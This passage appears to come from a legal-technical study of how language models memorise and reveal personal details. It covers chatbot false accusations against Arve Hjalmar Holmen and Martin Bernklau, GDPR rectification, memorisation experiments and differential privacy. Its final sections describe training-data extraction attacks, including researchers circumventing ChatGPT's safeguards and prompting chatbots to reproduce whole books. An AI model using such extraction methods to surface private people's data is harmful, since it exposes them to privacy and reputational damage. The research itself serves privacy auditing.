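With retrieval, the detail comes from a page the system found while answering, and the weights may contain nothing about the person. With invention, usually called hallucination, the detail has no source. One answer can mix any of these, as two complaints about chatbots show.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, the answer was that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years, as the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports. The answer also included an attempt to murder his third child. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number, sexes and ages of his children, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Holmen feared that people would believe the story because they would assume it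 had some basis in fact.

Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that the privacy organisation noyb searched newspaper archives for a real case that ChatGPT might have confused with the man's and found none. ChatGPT therefore almost certainly invented the murders, perhaps based on real reports of parents who killed their children.

The true details are harder to classify. The technology news site The Decoder called their origin unclear. ChatGPT probably didn't retrieve them from the web, because noyb said that it gained web search in an update after the false answer. One detail could easily be right by chance, but it is much less likely that all of them were. However, huge numbers of people ask chatbots about themselves, so a few answers will happen to fit, and those are the ones that lead to complaints. Memorisation is still the better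 explanation, though nobody has identified a training text with these details. Asking the same question many times about Norwegian names that belong to nobody would have helped to show how often the model's answers included three children or a murder.

On 20 March 2025 noyb (2025) filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it stopped producing inaccurate results. Holmen also wanted the authority to fine the company. By 30 June the Irish Data Protection Commission had taken over as the lead authority, and in early 2026 noyb still listed the case as pending.

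By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer. According to an agency report in Dawn (2025), noyb said this was because the chatbot now searched the web, and believed the false information remained in the system. That is possible, since adding web search doesn't change the model's weights. But one false answer shows only that the model's probability of producing the story was above zero. Asking the same model repeatedly with search turned off could show whether that probability was 30% or one in a million.

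### Martin Bernklau

Martin Bernklau had covered trials at the court in Tübingen, in south-west Germany, for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how it presented his articles. A transcript of the television report about him, on the video platform alugha, gives several of the answers. One described him as a 54-year-old charged with abusing children, and another as a 37-year-old drug addict who had escaped and taken a hostage. Copilot also described him as an undertaker who exploited grieving women, and it provided his address, telephone number and directions to his home. When he asked whether he was really a convicted father, the reply called it unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family.

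The crimes were real, or at least resembled cases the reporter had covered, but other people had stood trial for them. The common explanation is that Copilot's model was trained on his articles and associated his name with the words in them. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, argues this in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), but he only presumes that the articles were in the training data.

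The evidence for retrieval is better. Futurism notes that Bernklau used the version of Copilot built into Bing. Microsoft explains in its documentation for business customers that Copilot sends queries to Bing and composes its answer from the results. When a journalist asked about Bernklau soon after the broadcast, Copilot described the new controversy, which was too recent to have come from pre-training. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* adds that this answer linked to four videos, only one of which was Bernklau's. The others included footage of the Nuremberg trials and of a footballer singing the national anthem. Bernklau also said that the answers had been changing daily or even hourly for three months, which is normal for search results and filters but not for a model's weights.

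Retrieval is therefore also the more likely source of the first answers, though nobody has published the searches behind them. The model probably received pages with his byline and mistook the reporter for the defendant. German newspapers often leave out defendants' names, so his may have been the only full name on many of those pages. The misreading would then have come from the model's weights, which need not have contained anything about him.

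If so, removing his articles from the training data would not have solved the problem, and the articles were accurate, so there was nothing in them to correct. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* similarly argues that the false conclusion would have remained even if Microsoft had told him which articles Copilot relied on.

Prosecutors in Tübingen rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint because no real person had made the accusations. The Bavarian data protection authority contacted Microsoft, and the accusations disappeared but returned after three days. His lawyer sent Microsoft a cease-and-desist demand, according to The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024). For a time Copilot seemed to block his name completely, and by September 2024 it gave a prepared reply that he was not guilty.

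Ibrahim (2026), in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, reported in May that the journalist's attempt to take legal action had initially failed. The report doesn't name him, but the facts match Bernklau's case. Bernklau has had the false answers suppressed, at least for a while, but has won no ruling on whether Microsoft was responsible for them.

### When the answer is false

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". A controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate given the purpose it uses them for. Article 16, the right to rectification, lets people demand that a controller correct inaccurate data about them and, depending on the purpose, complete incomplete data. A false statement about an identifiable person is still information relating to that person, so Holmen and Bernklau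 need not show that a model memorised anything.

The companies have pointed to their warnings and terms of use. ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes. Jessica Heesen, an AI expert in the television report, said Copilot's terms described it as meant only for entertainment. The purpose of processing does affect how accurate data must be, and people don't expect a parody to be as accurate as a credit report. But this defence is hard to accept for a chatbot built into a search engine, which people use to find things out. Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer at noyb, called ChatGPT's small disclaimer clearly insufficient, and he is surely right when the output accuses someone of murder.

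Correction is a more serious difficulty. A newspaper can replace a wrong date in an article, but Holmen's supposed crime isn't stored in a single line of the weights that could be replaced. According to heise online, OpenAI's position in an earlier noyb complaint in Austria was that it could filter or block data about the complainant, but that this would affect everything about the person, including true statements. Such a block stops the false answer but doesn't supply a correct one, so it does at best half of what Article 16 describes.

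The data subject may also have to prove the error. In August 2023 Bavaria's highest administrative court placed this burden on a person who wanted a different date of birth in a civil register. The Bavarian State Commissioner for Data Protection (2023) summarised the decision. Holmen can easily prove that his children are alive, but it may be harder to prove that ChatGPT still calls him a murderer, because a regulator can ask dozens of times and miss an answer that appears once in a hundred.

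### When the answer was once true

A model can repeat a news report accurately and still mislead. For example, a model trained on the articles about BH, from the *GC and Others* case, could learn the suspicion against him thoroughly when its training data contains almost nothing about the case against him ending without a trial.

Suppose a higher court had acquitted Marta K. in 2012 and only one of the local papers had reported it. The training data would still contain forty copies of the agency's outdated story about her conviction, but only one report of the acquittal. A model that answered "convicted" would pass every test of memorisation. If the acquittal came after the developer had collected its training data, the weights couldn't contain it.

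A newspaper page carries a date, so the reader knows that things may have changed since. A chatbot can drop the date and turn "the court convicted Marta K. on Tuesday" into "Marta K. is a convicted thief". If she were later acquitted, that statement would be inaccurate, and she could demand a correction under Article 16. Even a dated answer would be incomplete if it left out the acquittal. In *GC*, the CJEU told search engines to put the current legal position first. That approach would suit a chatbot with retrieval, provided that the report of the acquittal was still online, but a chatbot that relies on its weights has no list of results to rearrange.

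In the real version of her story, she was convicted of theft, not acquitted, and the conviction is now spent. She could object to an answer that presented it as recent, and perhaps ask for a note that it is spent, but the note would mention the theft again, as the Belgian judges realised in G.'s case. If a chatbot gives the offence and the year correctly, there is nothing to rectify, so she has to ask for erasure.

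## Which details from news reports models retain

Marta K. has something to erase only if a model retained the reports of her theft. Most training text cannot be extracted from a model later, but models reproduce some of it word for word. Researchers know fairly well what determines whether a model retains text in general, but much less about names and offences in old news, which they have rarely tested separately.

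### Models trained on a newspaper's archive

The Japanese business newspaper Nikkei lets anyone read the opening of an article online and charges for the rest. In *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models*, Ishihara and Takahashi (2024) used this paywall to test memorization. They trained small GPT-2-style models, with 117 million weights, on the full text of articles from March 2010 to December 2021. They then gave the models the free openings of 1,000 of these articles and compared their continuations with the first sentence behind the paywall.

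The longest exact match from the newspaper models was 48 characters. Four general Japanese models, trained on Wikipedia and web text, reached only 12 to 19 characters on the same articles, so the longer match is probably not a coincidence. But the average match was under one character, because the models usually got even the first character wrong. The newspaper models' averages (0.56 to 0.95 characters) were close to those of the general models (0.58 to 0.88).

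The 48-character match is also less alarming than it sounds, because the model reproduced the article's wording but got the figure wrong. The passage comes from a stock market report and describes "basket trading", in which large investors buy and sell several shares at once. The article valued the trades at 6.5 billion yen, but the model gave 39.6 billion. Versions trained for longer gave 41.2 billion and 34.4 billion. They had learned how Nikkei phrases such a sentence but not the value of that day's trades, and a private person has more reason to worry about a model retaining facts than wording.

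Ishihara and Takahashi also tried membership inference, comparing the 1,000 articles with 1,000 others from January 2023, after the training data ended. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen training article above a randomly chosen new one, so it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect method. The best scores were about 0.6, far too low to determine whether a particular article was in the training data.

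A model can copy a long passage of news, but a very small one rarely does, even after training on the archive 60 times. The researchers didn't separately test how often it retains personal details, and their count of exact matches misses paraphrases.

In a second study, *Quantifying Memorization in Continual Pre-training with Japanese General or Industry-Specific Corpora*, Takahashi and Ishihara (2025) took a much larger model, Meta's openly available Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and trained it further on about 700 million tokens of Nikkei articles. During this training, the longest match rose from 15 to 27 characters, and the average from 1.0 to about 1.6. Most of the rise in the average came in the first quarter of the first pass through the articles.

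The best detection score was 0.689. The same method had scored 0.546 before the model trained on any of the articles, so most of the result comes from the training rather than from the different dates of the two groups. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Other researchers have found that models trained this way memorise relatively little, so ordinary training might have produced higher scores.

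The model also learned recurring names and phrases. It completed the official title of the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, which many articles must have contained. It also reproduced Nikkei's standard sentence about German government bonds, but with a yield of −0.343% where the article had −0.179%. Marta K.'s offence, like the yield, is one specific detail in a familiar kind of sentence. However, bond yields change every day, so the archive contains hundreds of different values, whereas all the reports about her name the same offence.

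### Biographies and court cases inserted on purpose

Sentences that recur often in a newspaper archive are also easy to predict, which makes the effect of repetition hard to isolate. To separate the two, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, inserted each passage into ordinary web text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. They first removed web pages that overlapped with the passages, so the counts are accurate. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of this text, along with matching models trained without the insertions.

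Some of the inserted passages were biographies of fictional people, each giving a nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and random identification code. Others were the opening sentences of real cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which contain biographical details about the person bringing the case. These openings resemble newspaper court reports more closely than anything else in the experiment.

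The researchers then varied how much the questioner already knew. In the easiest test, the model received the whole biography except for one detail and chose the missing detail from a list, usually of ten. In harder tests, it received only the text before the detail or, in the hardest, only the name. It then either chose the detail from a list or wrote its own answer.

The 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens needed only 16 copies to supply the missing details with close to 100% accuracy when it was given the most text. This was true for both the court cases and the biographies. Accuracy was considerably lower when the model was given only the name. An employer who types an applicant's name into a chatbot is therefore in a weaker position than somebody who has half of the old article. Wei and colleagues couldn't run the name-only test on the court cases because the texts didn't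 make clear enough which kind of detail was missing.

Some details were easier to recover than others from the same biography:

- The models reproduced email addresses accurately in every version of the test. The larger model trained on 500 billion tokens also picked the right address from a list of similar ones 86% of the time when the biography had many copies.
- When the models received only the name and nationality, they chose the right occupation less than half the time, even after many copies, although they were almost always right about the other details.
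- The models could write out the identification code when they had the rest of the biography, but never from the name alone.
- Even models that had seen none of the biographies often got the nationality right, presumably by guessing from the name.

The biographies did not include an offence, and these results cannot safely predict how well models would have retained one. They do show that a model can retain one fact from a report without retaining the rest.

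Wei and colleagues show most of their results on recall by number of copies only in graphs, but they give exact detection scores for the fictional biographies. The scores below are for models trained on 500 billion tokens and come from the simplest detection method, which measures how well the model predicts the text.

| Copies in the training data | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
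| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy is almost undetectable, and the larger model needs far fewer copies than the smaller one to reach the same score. However, detection is easier than recall.

News reports can repeat a detail in identical text, as when many websites run the same agency story, or in different words, as when several reporters cover the same trial. To compare the two, Wei and colleagues trained further models on reworded versions of the biographies. When the questioner knew everything except one detail, the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy dropped from 100% with identical copies to 89% with reworded ones. But when the questioner knew only the name and there were many copies, the model trained on reworded versions did better, apparently because it had learned to connect the person with the fact,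 and not just one sentence with the next. A detail that several reporters put in their own words may therefore be easier to extract with a plain question than one that a hundred sites copied.

Repetition matters less in some other settings. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examined models trained further on smaller, specialised collections and found that the frequency of a personal detail predicted poorly whether the model memorised it. In one collection, details in document headers were among the most frequent but were irrelevant to the task, and the models memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) about tenfold. This is consistent with Hubble, which varied only the number of copies, but it means that a count of copies alone can mislead when the details differ in their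 position in the text or their relevance to the task. The study also found that memorisation differed between languages, even with the same training data.

### Dilution and forgetting

The number of copies relative to the rest of the training data also matters. Wei and colleagues inserted the same passages into the 100-billion-token and the 500-billion-token collections. For nearly every kind of text they tested, recall in the larger collection rose more slowly as the number of copies increased. They call this dilution and recommend it as a protection, since a developer who can't find the sensitive pages can at least add more text to the training data.

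Dilution is a by-product of something developers do anyway, but they usually make the model larger at the same time, which reduces the benefit. In the table, increasing the model's size from 1 billion to 8 billion weights raised the score for 16 copies from 0.70 to 0.90 on the same 500 billion tokens.

To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models, each with 1 billion weights, and inserted the passages only during one half or one quarter of training. If all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model no longer recalled the passages. If they came in the last quarter, it recalled more than a model given them throughout training. In versions saved during training, recall of a passage inserted 256 times rose until the last copy and then declined.

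"Early" here means early in training, so models do not necessarily forget old news. Developers commonly shuffle their data, as Wei and colleagues did, so a report from 2011 can be among the last texts a model trains on. Forgetting in one model also does not carry over to the next, which trains from the beginning on much the same pages.

Wei and colleagues suggest that developers put sensitive data first in training. For news, this would require a program that recognises sensitive reports. Without one, a developer could move all crime reporting to the start, but the model would also lose information about convictions that voters and customers have good reason to ask about.

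Information can also remain in a model after it seems forgotten. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), which examines how further training can revive private information, cites several studies in which information could still be recovered after models had largely stopped giving it in answer to direct questions. Wei and colleagues likewise say their tests give a lower bound on what the models memorised.

### People whom few pages mention

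Most people in local news appear on far fewer pages than the people researchers usually test. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) compared 100 well-known people with 100 lesser-known ones, all from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The groups differed in how many people viewed their Wikipedia pages, how long the pages were, and how many languages they were in. The study covered each person's occupation, languages, birthplace, sex and citizenship.

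For each fact, Staufer measured whether a model assigned a higher probability to the true statement than to 100 false ones. For example, "Anna Berg is a nurse" had to be more probable than "Anna Berg is a carpenter". Staufer corrected the score for what the model would predict about any person, and about people with similar names, so that a correct guess based on the name wouldn't count. A fact counted as memorised only if the true version ranked first in all eleven wordings of the sentence.

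Every model had memorised more about the well-known people than about the lesser-known ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of the facts about the lesser-known ones. One Mistral model had memorised nothing about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people.

These figures are low partly because the counting rule is strict. When one successful wording was enough, the same Llama model exceeded 80% for every kind of fact about the well-known group. Staufer points out that the looser rule may fit data protection law better, since the legal test is whether somebody could reasonably obtain the information, not whether every question succeeds.

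Even the lesser-known people had an entry in a public database, but Marta K. doesn't. The collection of test sentences includes the category "convicted of", but the experiment on the 200 people left it out and used only the five most common categories.

A model may recall a fact poorly because it learned the fact and then lost it. Every training text adjusts the same weights, so later texts can undo what a rare one contributed. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, using simple artificial models trained on a mixture of 32 tasks. They withheld a rare task for a while and then brought it back. Small models learned the task briefly but lost it before it next appeared, while larger models kept some of what they had learned and built on it.

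In their mathematical account, each feature that a model could learn has a utility

u = π × λ,

where π is how often the task comes up and λ is how much the feature helps with it. A model with room for N features ends up with the N most useful ones. A rare feature therefore survives only if its utility is higher than that of the least useful common feature the model would otherwise keep. A larger model has room for more features, which lowers the bar. Huang and colleagues then added invented tasks to ordinary text and trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on it. Only the larger ones learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

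The evidence for this account comes from tasks rather than facts about people, and even the largest of the models tested is small by current standards. But the account fits Hubble's finding that larger models need fewer copies. It also gives reason to doubt that Hubble's finding on forgetting applies to larger models, because Wei and colleagues tested timing only on their models with 1 billion weights. If larger models lose less between copies, they may retain an early report that a small model would have forgotten.

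Another explanation is that the model retains the fact but can't produce it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) disagree with earlier researchers, including Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, who mostly attributed errors about rare facts to a failure to learn them. Calderon's team tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. First they gave each model the original article up to the point where the fact appeared and had it continue, which tests whether the fact is in the weights. Then they asked ordinary questions about the fact, in different wordings and in both directions, such as where a band first played and which band first played there.

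GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95 to 98% of the facts in their original context, but without reasoning first, they couldn't reliably answer questions about 25 to 33% of them. The gap between popular and obscure facts was only a few percentage points when the models completed facts in context, and often more than 25 when they answered questions without reasoning. Reasoning first let them recover 40 to 65% of the facts they had retained but couldn't otherwise recall.

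This makes a chatbot's failure to give details about a person weaker evidence that the model retained none. A 2023 model that gave no details had quite possibly retained none, but a recent one may have retained them and need only a better question, some context or more time to reason. More capable models could therefore make old details easier to reach even if the training data stay the same.

The 95% figure should not be applied to court reports, though, because developers favour Wikipedia as training data, many other sites copy it, and even a rarely visited Wikipedia page is better represented than a short item in a local paper. A larger model also doesn't necessarily recall more. In Staufer's test, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights scored slightly lower on lesser-known people (18.7%) than the version with 8 billion.

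### Removing duplicates and adding noise

Developers can also act before or during training. The less demanding method is deduplication, which removes repeated text from the training data. Wei and colleagues recommend it but didn't measure its effect. Judging by their detection scores, cutting 64 copies of a biography to one would lower the larger model's score from perfect to 0.54.

Deduplication removes only text that the software recognises as a copy. Websites shorten agency reports and rewrite their opening lines, and separate reports of the same trial are not duplicates. Deduplication also doesn't help if the developer then trains on the data several times. Takahashi and Ishihara removed duplicates from the Nikkei articles before training, and the matches still grew longer. Removing duplicates may also lower the model's quality.

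Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Suppose D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ in one record, M is the training procedure, which involves chance, and S is any set of models that could result. The procedure is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. To provide this protection, the developer caps each training example's influence on the weights and adds random noise to every weight update.

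In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way from the start. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is long enough for most local court reports. Google estimates that models trained this way are about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers one sequence, so copies weaken it quickly. With k copies in separate sequences, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). For ε = 2, one copy gives a factor of about 7, three copies about 400, and forty copies a number with 35 digits, which guarantees no meaningful protection. These factors are worst-case limits, and the real effect of forty copies may be far smaller. Still, differential privacy needs deduplication to be of much use for agency news. A developer could instead treat everything about one person as a single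 record, but would first have to find all of it and then add more noise.

The loss of quality is hard to avoid because the method keeps a model from learning much from any single document, whether that document reports a theft or contains the only good description of a rare disease. This is a serious drawback for a general chatbot, but it is easier to justify for a model trained on medical or court files, where single documents are mostly about individuals.

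### Three local reports and forty agency copies

A search found no experiments on people who were once in the news but no longer attract public interest. Staufer's comparison comes nearest, but little-known people may never have been in the news. What models retain about people who have faded from the news has to be inferred from the general findings.

Nothing in those findings suggests that training treats a story no longer in the news differently from a current one. Only the number of surviving pages, their wording and their place in the training data matter. A person who was in many papers for one week in 2011 may therefore be better represented in a model than somebody in the news today. Researchers could test this without exposing anyone by inserting invented convictions into training data, as Wei and colleagues did with invented biographies, and giving only some of the invented people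 later coverage.

Suppose first that only the three local reports about Marta K. had entered the training data. The closest number tested in Hubble is four copies. At that level, the larger model, trained on 500 billion tokens, had a detection score of 0.65. Commercial models train on far more text. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, and three reports in 15 trillion tokens are the same proportion as a tenth of a report in 500 billion. A model trained on that much text would very probably not mention the theft when asked about her.

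The agency copies make this less certain. Forty copies fall between Hubble's levels of 16 and 64, at which detection was nearly perfect and the models could supply a missing detail from the surrounding text. But forty copies in 15 trillion tokens are proportionally equivalent to only 1.3 copies in 500 billion, where one copy was almost undetectable. This calculation assumes that only the proportion matters, which Wei and colleagues didn't establish because they compared just two sizes of training data. The largest chatbots also have many times more weights than the models in Hubble, so they should retain more at the same proportion. A large model might continue the agency report if given its first sentences, but would probably be much less likely to mention the theft if given only her name.

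She may be at greater risk from a smaller project, such as a regional publisher training an existing model further on its own archive, as Takahashi and Ishihara did with Nikkei's. A single report in 700 million tokens would make up the same proportion as about 700 copies in 500 billion. It would also come at the end of training, when Hubble's models retained the most. Proportion alone can't be decisive, since the Nikkei model still matched fewer than two characters of an article on average. But the archive would contain the local reports with her full name, and the model's most likely users would be the newspaper's own readers, some of whom know her.

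## How memorised personal details are extracted

How much someone can learn about Marta K. by querying a model depends largely on what they already know. Someone who has the court report can enter the start of it and check whether the model continues the text. Someone who has only her name can ask about her, and someone with no particular person in mind can have the model generate thousands of pages and search them for details about real people. The same model may reveal nothing in one of these tests and a great deal in another.

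### Continuing a known passage

The usual test is the verbatim one described earlier, commonly with a 50-token opening and a 50-token continuation, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

Requiring a long match between a model's output and its training data guards against coincidence. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) looked for accidental overlaps using news articles newer than the training data. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, so they required matches of twice that length to be safe.

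Shorter matches are much less reliable evidence of memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public, on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training. The version with 32 billion weights wrote the correct next ten tokens for 7.54% of the older passages. It did so about 24% as often for the newer passages, which it could not have memorised. Roughly a quarter of the apparent hits therefore came from text that was easy to predict. Marta K.'s offence is a single word, so a tester checking whether a model has memorised it needs some other way to rule out a guess.

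The tester has to supply the first half of the passage, though, and Nasr and colleagues call text "extractable" only if someone can obtain it without having the training data.

### Letting the model write freely

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early demonstration of this harder kind of extraction. The researchers chose GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, partly because its training text came from public web pages, so the study would expose little that was secret. OpenAI had never released that text as a collection, so the researchers could not consult it during the search.

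The model generated 600,000 texts of 256 tokens each. A third had no prompt. Another third also had no prompt, but were generated with extra randomness in the first 20 tokens to make them more varied. The rest were prompted with five to ten tokens of ordinary web text.

The researchers then ranked the texts by how likely they were to contain memorised material. The simplest score was perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text of n tokens:

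perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)).

If the model gives every token a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2; at 10%, it is 10. A memorised passage should have low perplexity, but so do a list of the numbers from 1 to 100 and a repeated phrase. To infer whether text generated by the model was in its training data, a task called membership inference, Carlini and colleagues therefore compared the text's perplexity with a second measure of predictability, such as its perplexity under a smaller version of GPT-2 or its size after compression with the standard program zlib. Zlib easily compresses a repeated phrase but can barely compress a phone number. If GPT-2 nevertheless predicts the number well, the number was probably in its training data.

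The researchers ranked each of the three sets of texts by six scores and took 100 texts from near the top of each of the 18 rankings. They searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI then checked the texts against the training data, which confirmed 604 memorised examples among the 1,800 texts. The best results came from using the zlib score to rank the texts begun from web text, where 67 of 100 contained memorised material.

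News was the largest category, with 109 of the 604 examples. Another 46 examples named individuals, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private people. Carlini and colleagues excluded news from their count of named individuals, so the study doesn't show how many of the news texts named somebody like Marta K.

In one generated text, GPT-2 combined two real events into a false accusation. It wrote a news article about the murder of a woman in 2013 and attributed the murder to one of the victims of a 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando. No training document contained both stories. The mix-up in Martin Bernklau's case probably began with retrieved pages, but GPT-2 generated its article from its weights alone.

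Some of the memorised text had since disappeared from its original web pages. The researchers could identify it only because Google still had cached copies, and they warned that a model could become an unintentional archive of deleted material. Their example was a set of error logs from a badly configured server, but a deleted court report could survive in the same way.

The 604 examples amount to about 0.1% of the texts GPT-2 generated, and the true share is higher, since the researchers inspected only 1,800 of them. Free sampling can show that a model leaks personal details, but it is a poor test of whether the model leaks one private person's details. Carlini and colleagues weren't looking for anyone in particular, and a model could produce millions of pages without mentioning a theft in a small town.

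### What commercial chatbots have released

GPT-2 only continued text, whereas companies train chatbots to answer questions and refuse some requests. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues circumvented ChatGPT's safeguards and recovered more than 10,000 training examples. Nasr, Rando and colleagues again recovered thousands of examples in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025).

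In the 2023 study, the researchers searched 15,000 of the resulting outputs for phone numbers, addresses, birthdays and similar details, and compared what they found with nine terabytes of web text. Of these outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information. This figure doesn't measure everyday use, because the researchers deliberately provoked the outputs. When they gave ChatGPT random fragments of web text instead, only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote belonged to a copied passage.

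Some newer chatbots have reproduced long passages without such provocation. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and asked them to continue (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Repeated requests yielded 76.8% of the book from Gemini and 70.3% from Grok, nearly word for word.

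That is an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books under copyright, and most of their attempts yielded no more than a tenth of the text. A famous novel is also quoted and copied all over the web, unlike a court report. The experiment shows that a commercial chatbot can retain a great deal of text and reproduce it when simply asked, but it provides no evidence of how often the same chatbots reveal a private person's old conviction.

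### Ranking a true detail against false ones

Novels and random samples of output are little help with an erasure request, because it concerns one person. Staufer built WikiMem for such requests. It is the set of true and false statements used in the earlier comparison of well-known and lesser-known people.

Staufer searched all of Wikidata and kept the 243 kinds of detail that it records for at least 100 people, including spouse, blood type and "convicted of". Each kind has sentence templates with varied wordings, for a total of 5,650. The 100 false alternatives come from other people's entries. The tester has to know the true value beforehand.

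To correct for common details and suggestive names, Staufer starts from a measure of surprise, the negative log-likelihood,

S = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens),

which is lower the more probable the sentence. The score for a detail v is then

score(v) = [S(generic, v) − S(person, v)] − [S(generic, v) − average S(similar names, v)].

"Generic" stands for a sentence that says "this person" instead of a name. The first bracket measures how much the real name makes the detail more probable. The second subtracts the effect of a similar-looking name. Staufer's formula allows a different weight for the second bracket, but the experiments used a weight of 1. With that weight, the generic terms cancel, so the score is the average surprise with similar names minus the surprise with the real one.

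Here is how it might work for "Marta K. was convicted of theft", with invented numbers, three false alternatives instead of 100, and the surprise counted for the offence alone:

| Offence | "This person" | Similar names | Marta K. | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft (true) | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Arson | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Fraud | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Assault | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | −0.2 |

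The surprise of 2.3 for theft corresponds to a probability of 10%, and the 1.9 for fraud to 15%, so the model gives fraud a higher probability than theft for Marta K. But it gives fraud a high probability for everybody, whereas theft is about three times as probable with her name as with a similar name. Theft has the highest score, 1.1 ahead of the runner-up, and this wording counts as a hit. Staufer measures the strength of the association by comparing this lead with the typical lead among all the candidates.

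In this example, a user who asked the model what Marta K. had done would be told "fraud" more often than "theft". The ranking can therefore detect a trace of the report in the weights even if an ordinary user would seldom see it in an answer.

Lucky guesses are less of a problem here than in most tests, because a true detail ranked against 100 false alternatives would come first by chance about 1% of the time. Staufer's looser count requires just one success in eleven wordings, which could raise the figure to about 10%.

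Staufer tested 15 openly available models from the Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 410 million to 70 billion weights. The smallest Pythia model had memorised 4.4% of the facts about lesser-known people, and nothing about 31 of the 100. The 8-billion-weight Llama model had memorised the 22.4% already mentioned, and nothing about three people. Larger models tended to prefer the true facts by a wider margin, even when they hadn't memorised more of them.

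The models did worse when Staufer put other true facts about the person before the test sentence. This seems to contradict the Hubble experiment, where more context made details easier to recover. The likely reason for the difference is that Hubble's context was text the model had trained on, while Staufer's was newly written. Knowing more about Marta K. may therefore help a tester less than having the newspaper's exact words.

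The test also inherits Wikidata's weaknesses, because Staufer accepted any value recorded there without checking whether it was still current. A false alternative can also rank above the recorded value merely because it fits the sentence better.

### Testing ordinary people's names in a chatbot

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, turned the method into a tool that people could use on themselves. Chat services don't let outsiders measure the probability of a chosen sentence, so the tool instead sends the chatbot a sentence whose last word is cut off after two letters and asks for the complete word. It uses five wordings for each detail, and tries each one with the first two letters of the true answer and with 20 random beginnings. It then ranks the answers, mainly by how often they appear.

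The first test covered eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok-3, and used 100 famous people and 100 invented names. The models' answers converged on one value much more often for the famous people. Convergence didn't guarantee accuracy, as many models kept answering "ambidextrous" when asked which hand a person used and "+1" when asked for a phone number.

303 residents of 19 EU countries tested their own names on GPT-4o, choosing from 50 kinds of detail. They judged 45% of its top answers correct, and accuracy was at least 60% for 11 of the 50 kinds. The model was most accurate on sex, at 94%, and also did well on sexual orientation, native language, and eye and hair colour.

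These numbers are striking for people with no public profile, but Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that the model could have inferred or guessed many of the details. Participants whose names revealed their national or cultural background reported 50.3% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for the others. Accuracy was no higher for people with rare names than for people with common ones, although a rare name should make a memorised record easier to find.

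Accuracy was also almost twice as high for details that participants had seen or put online (60.8%) as for the rest (32.2%). Memorisation would produce this difference. However, sex was the detail that people chose most often, most of them had it online, and it can usually be guessed from a first name.

Staufer and Morehouse cite eye colour as evidence that GPT-4o was not merely guessing, because it was often right even about people with blue eyes. The tool's design weakens this argument. Its random beginnings always contain a vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr", for blue, brown and green, could come only from the participant's own answer. The tool corrects for what the model would predict about an unnamed person, which should remove some of this effect but probably not all.

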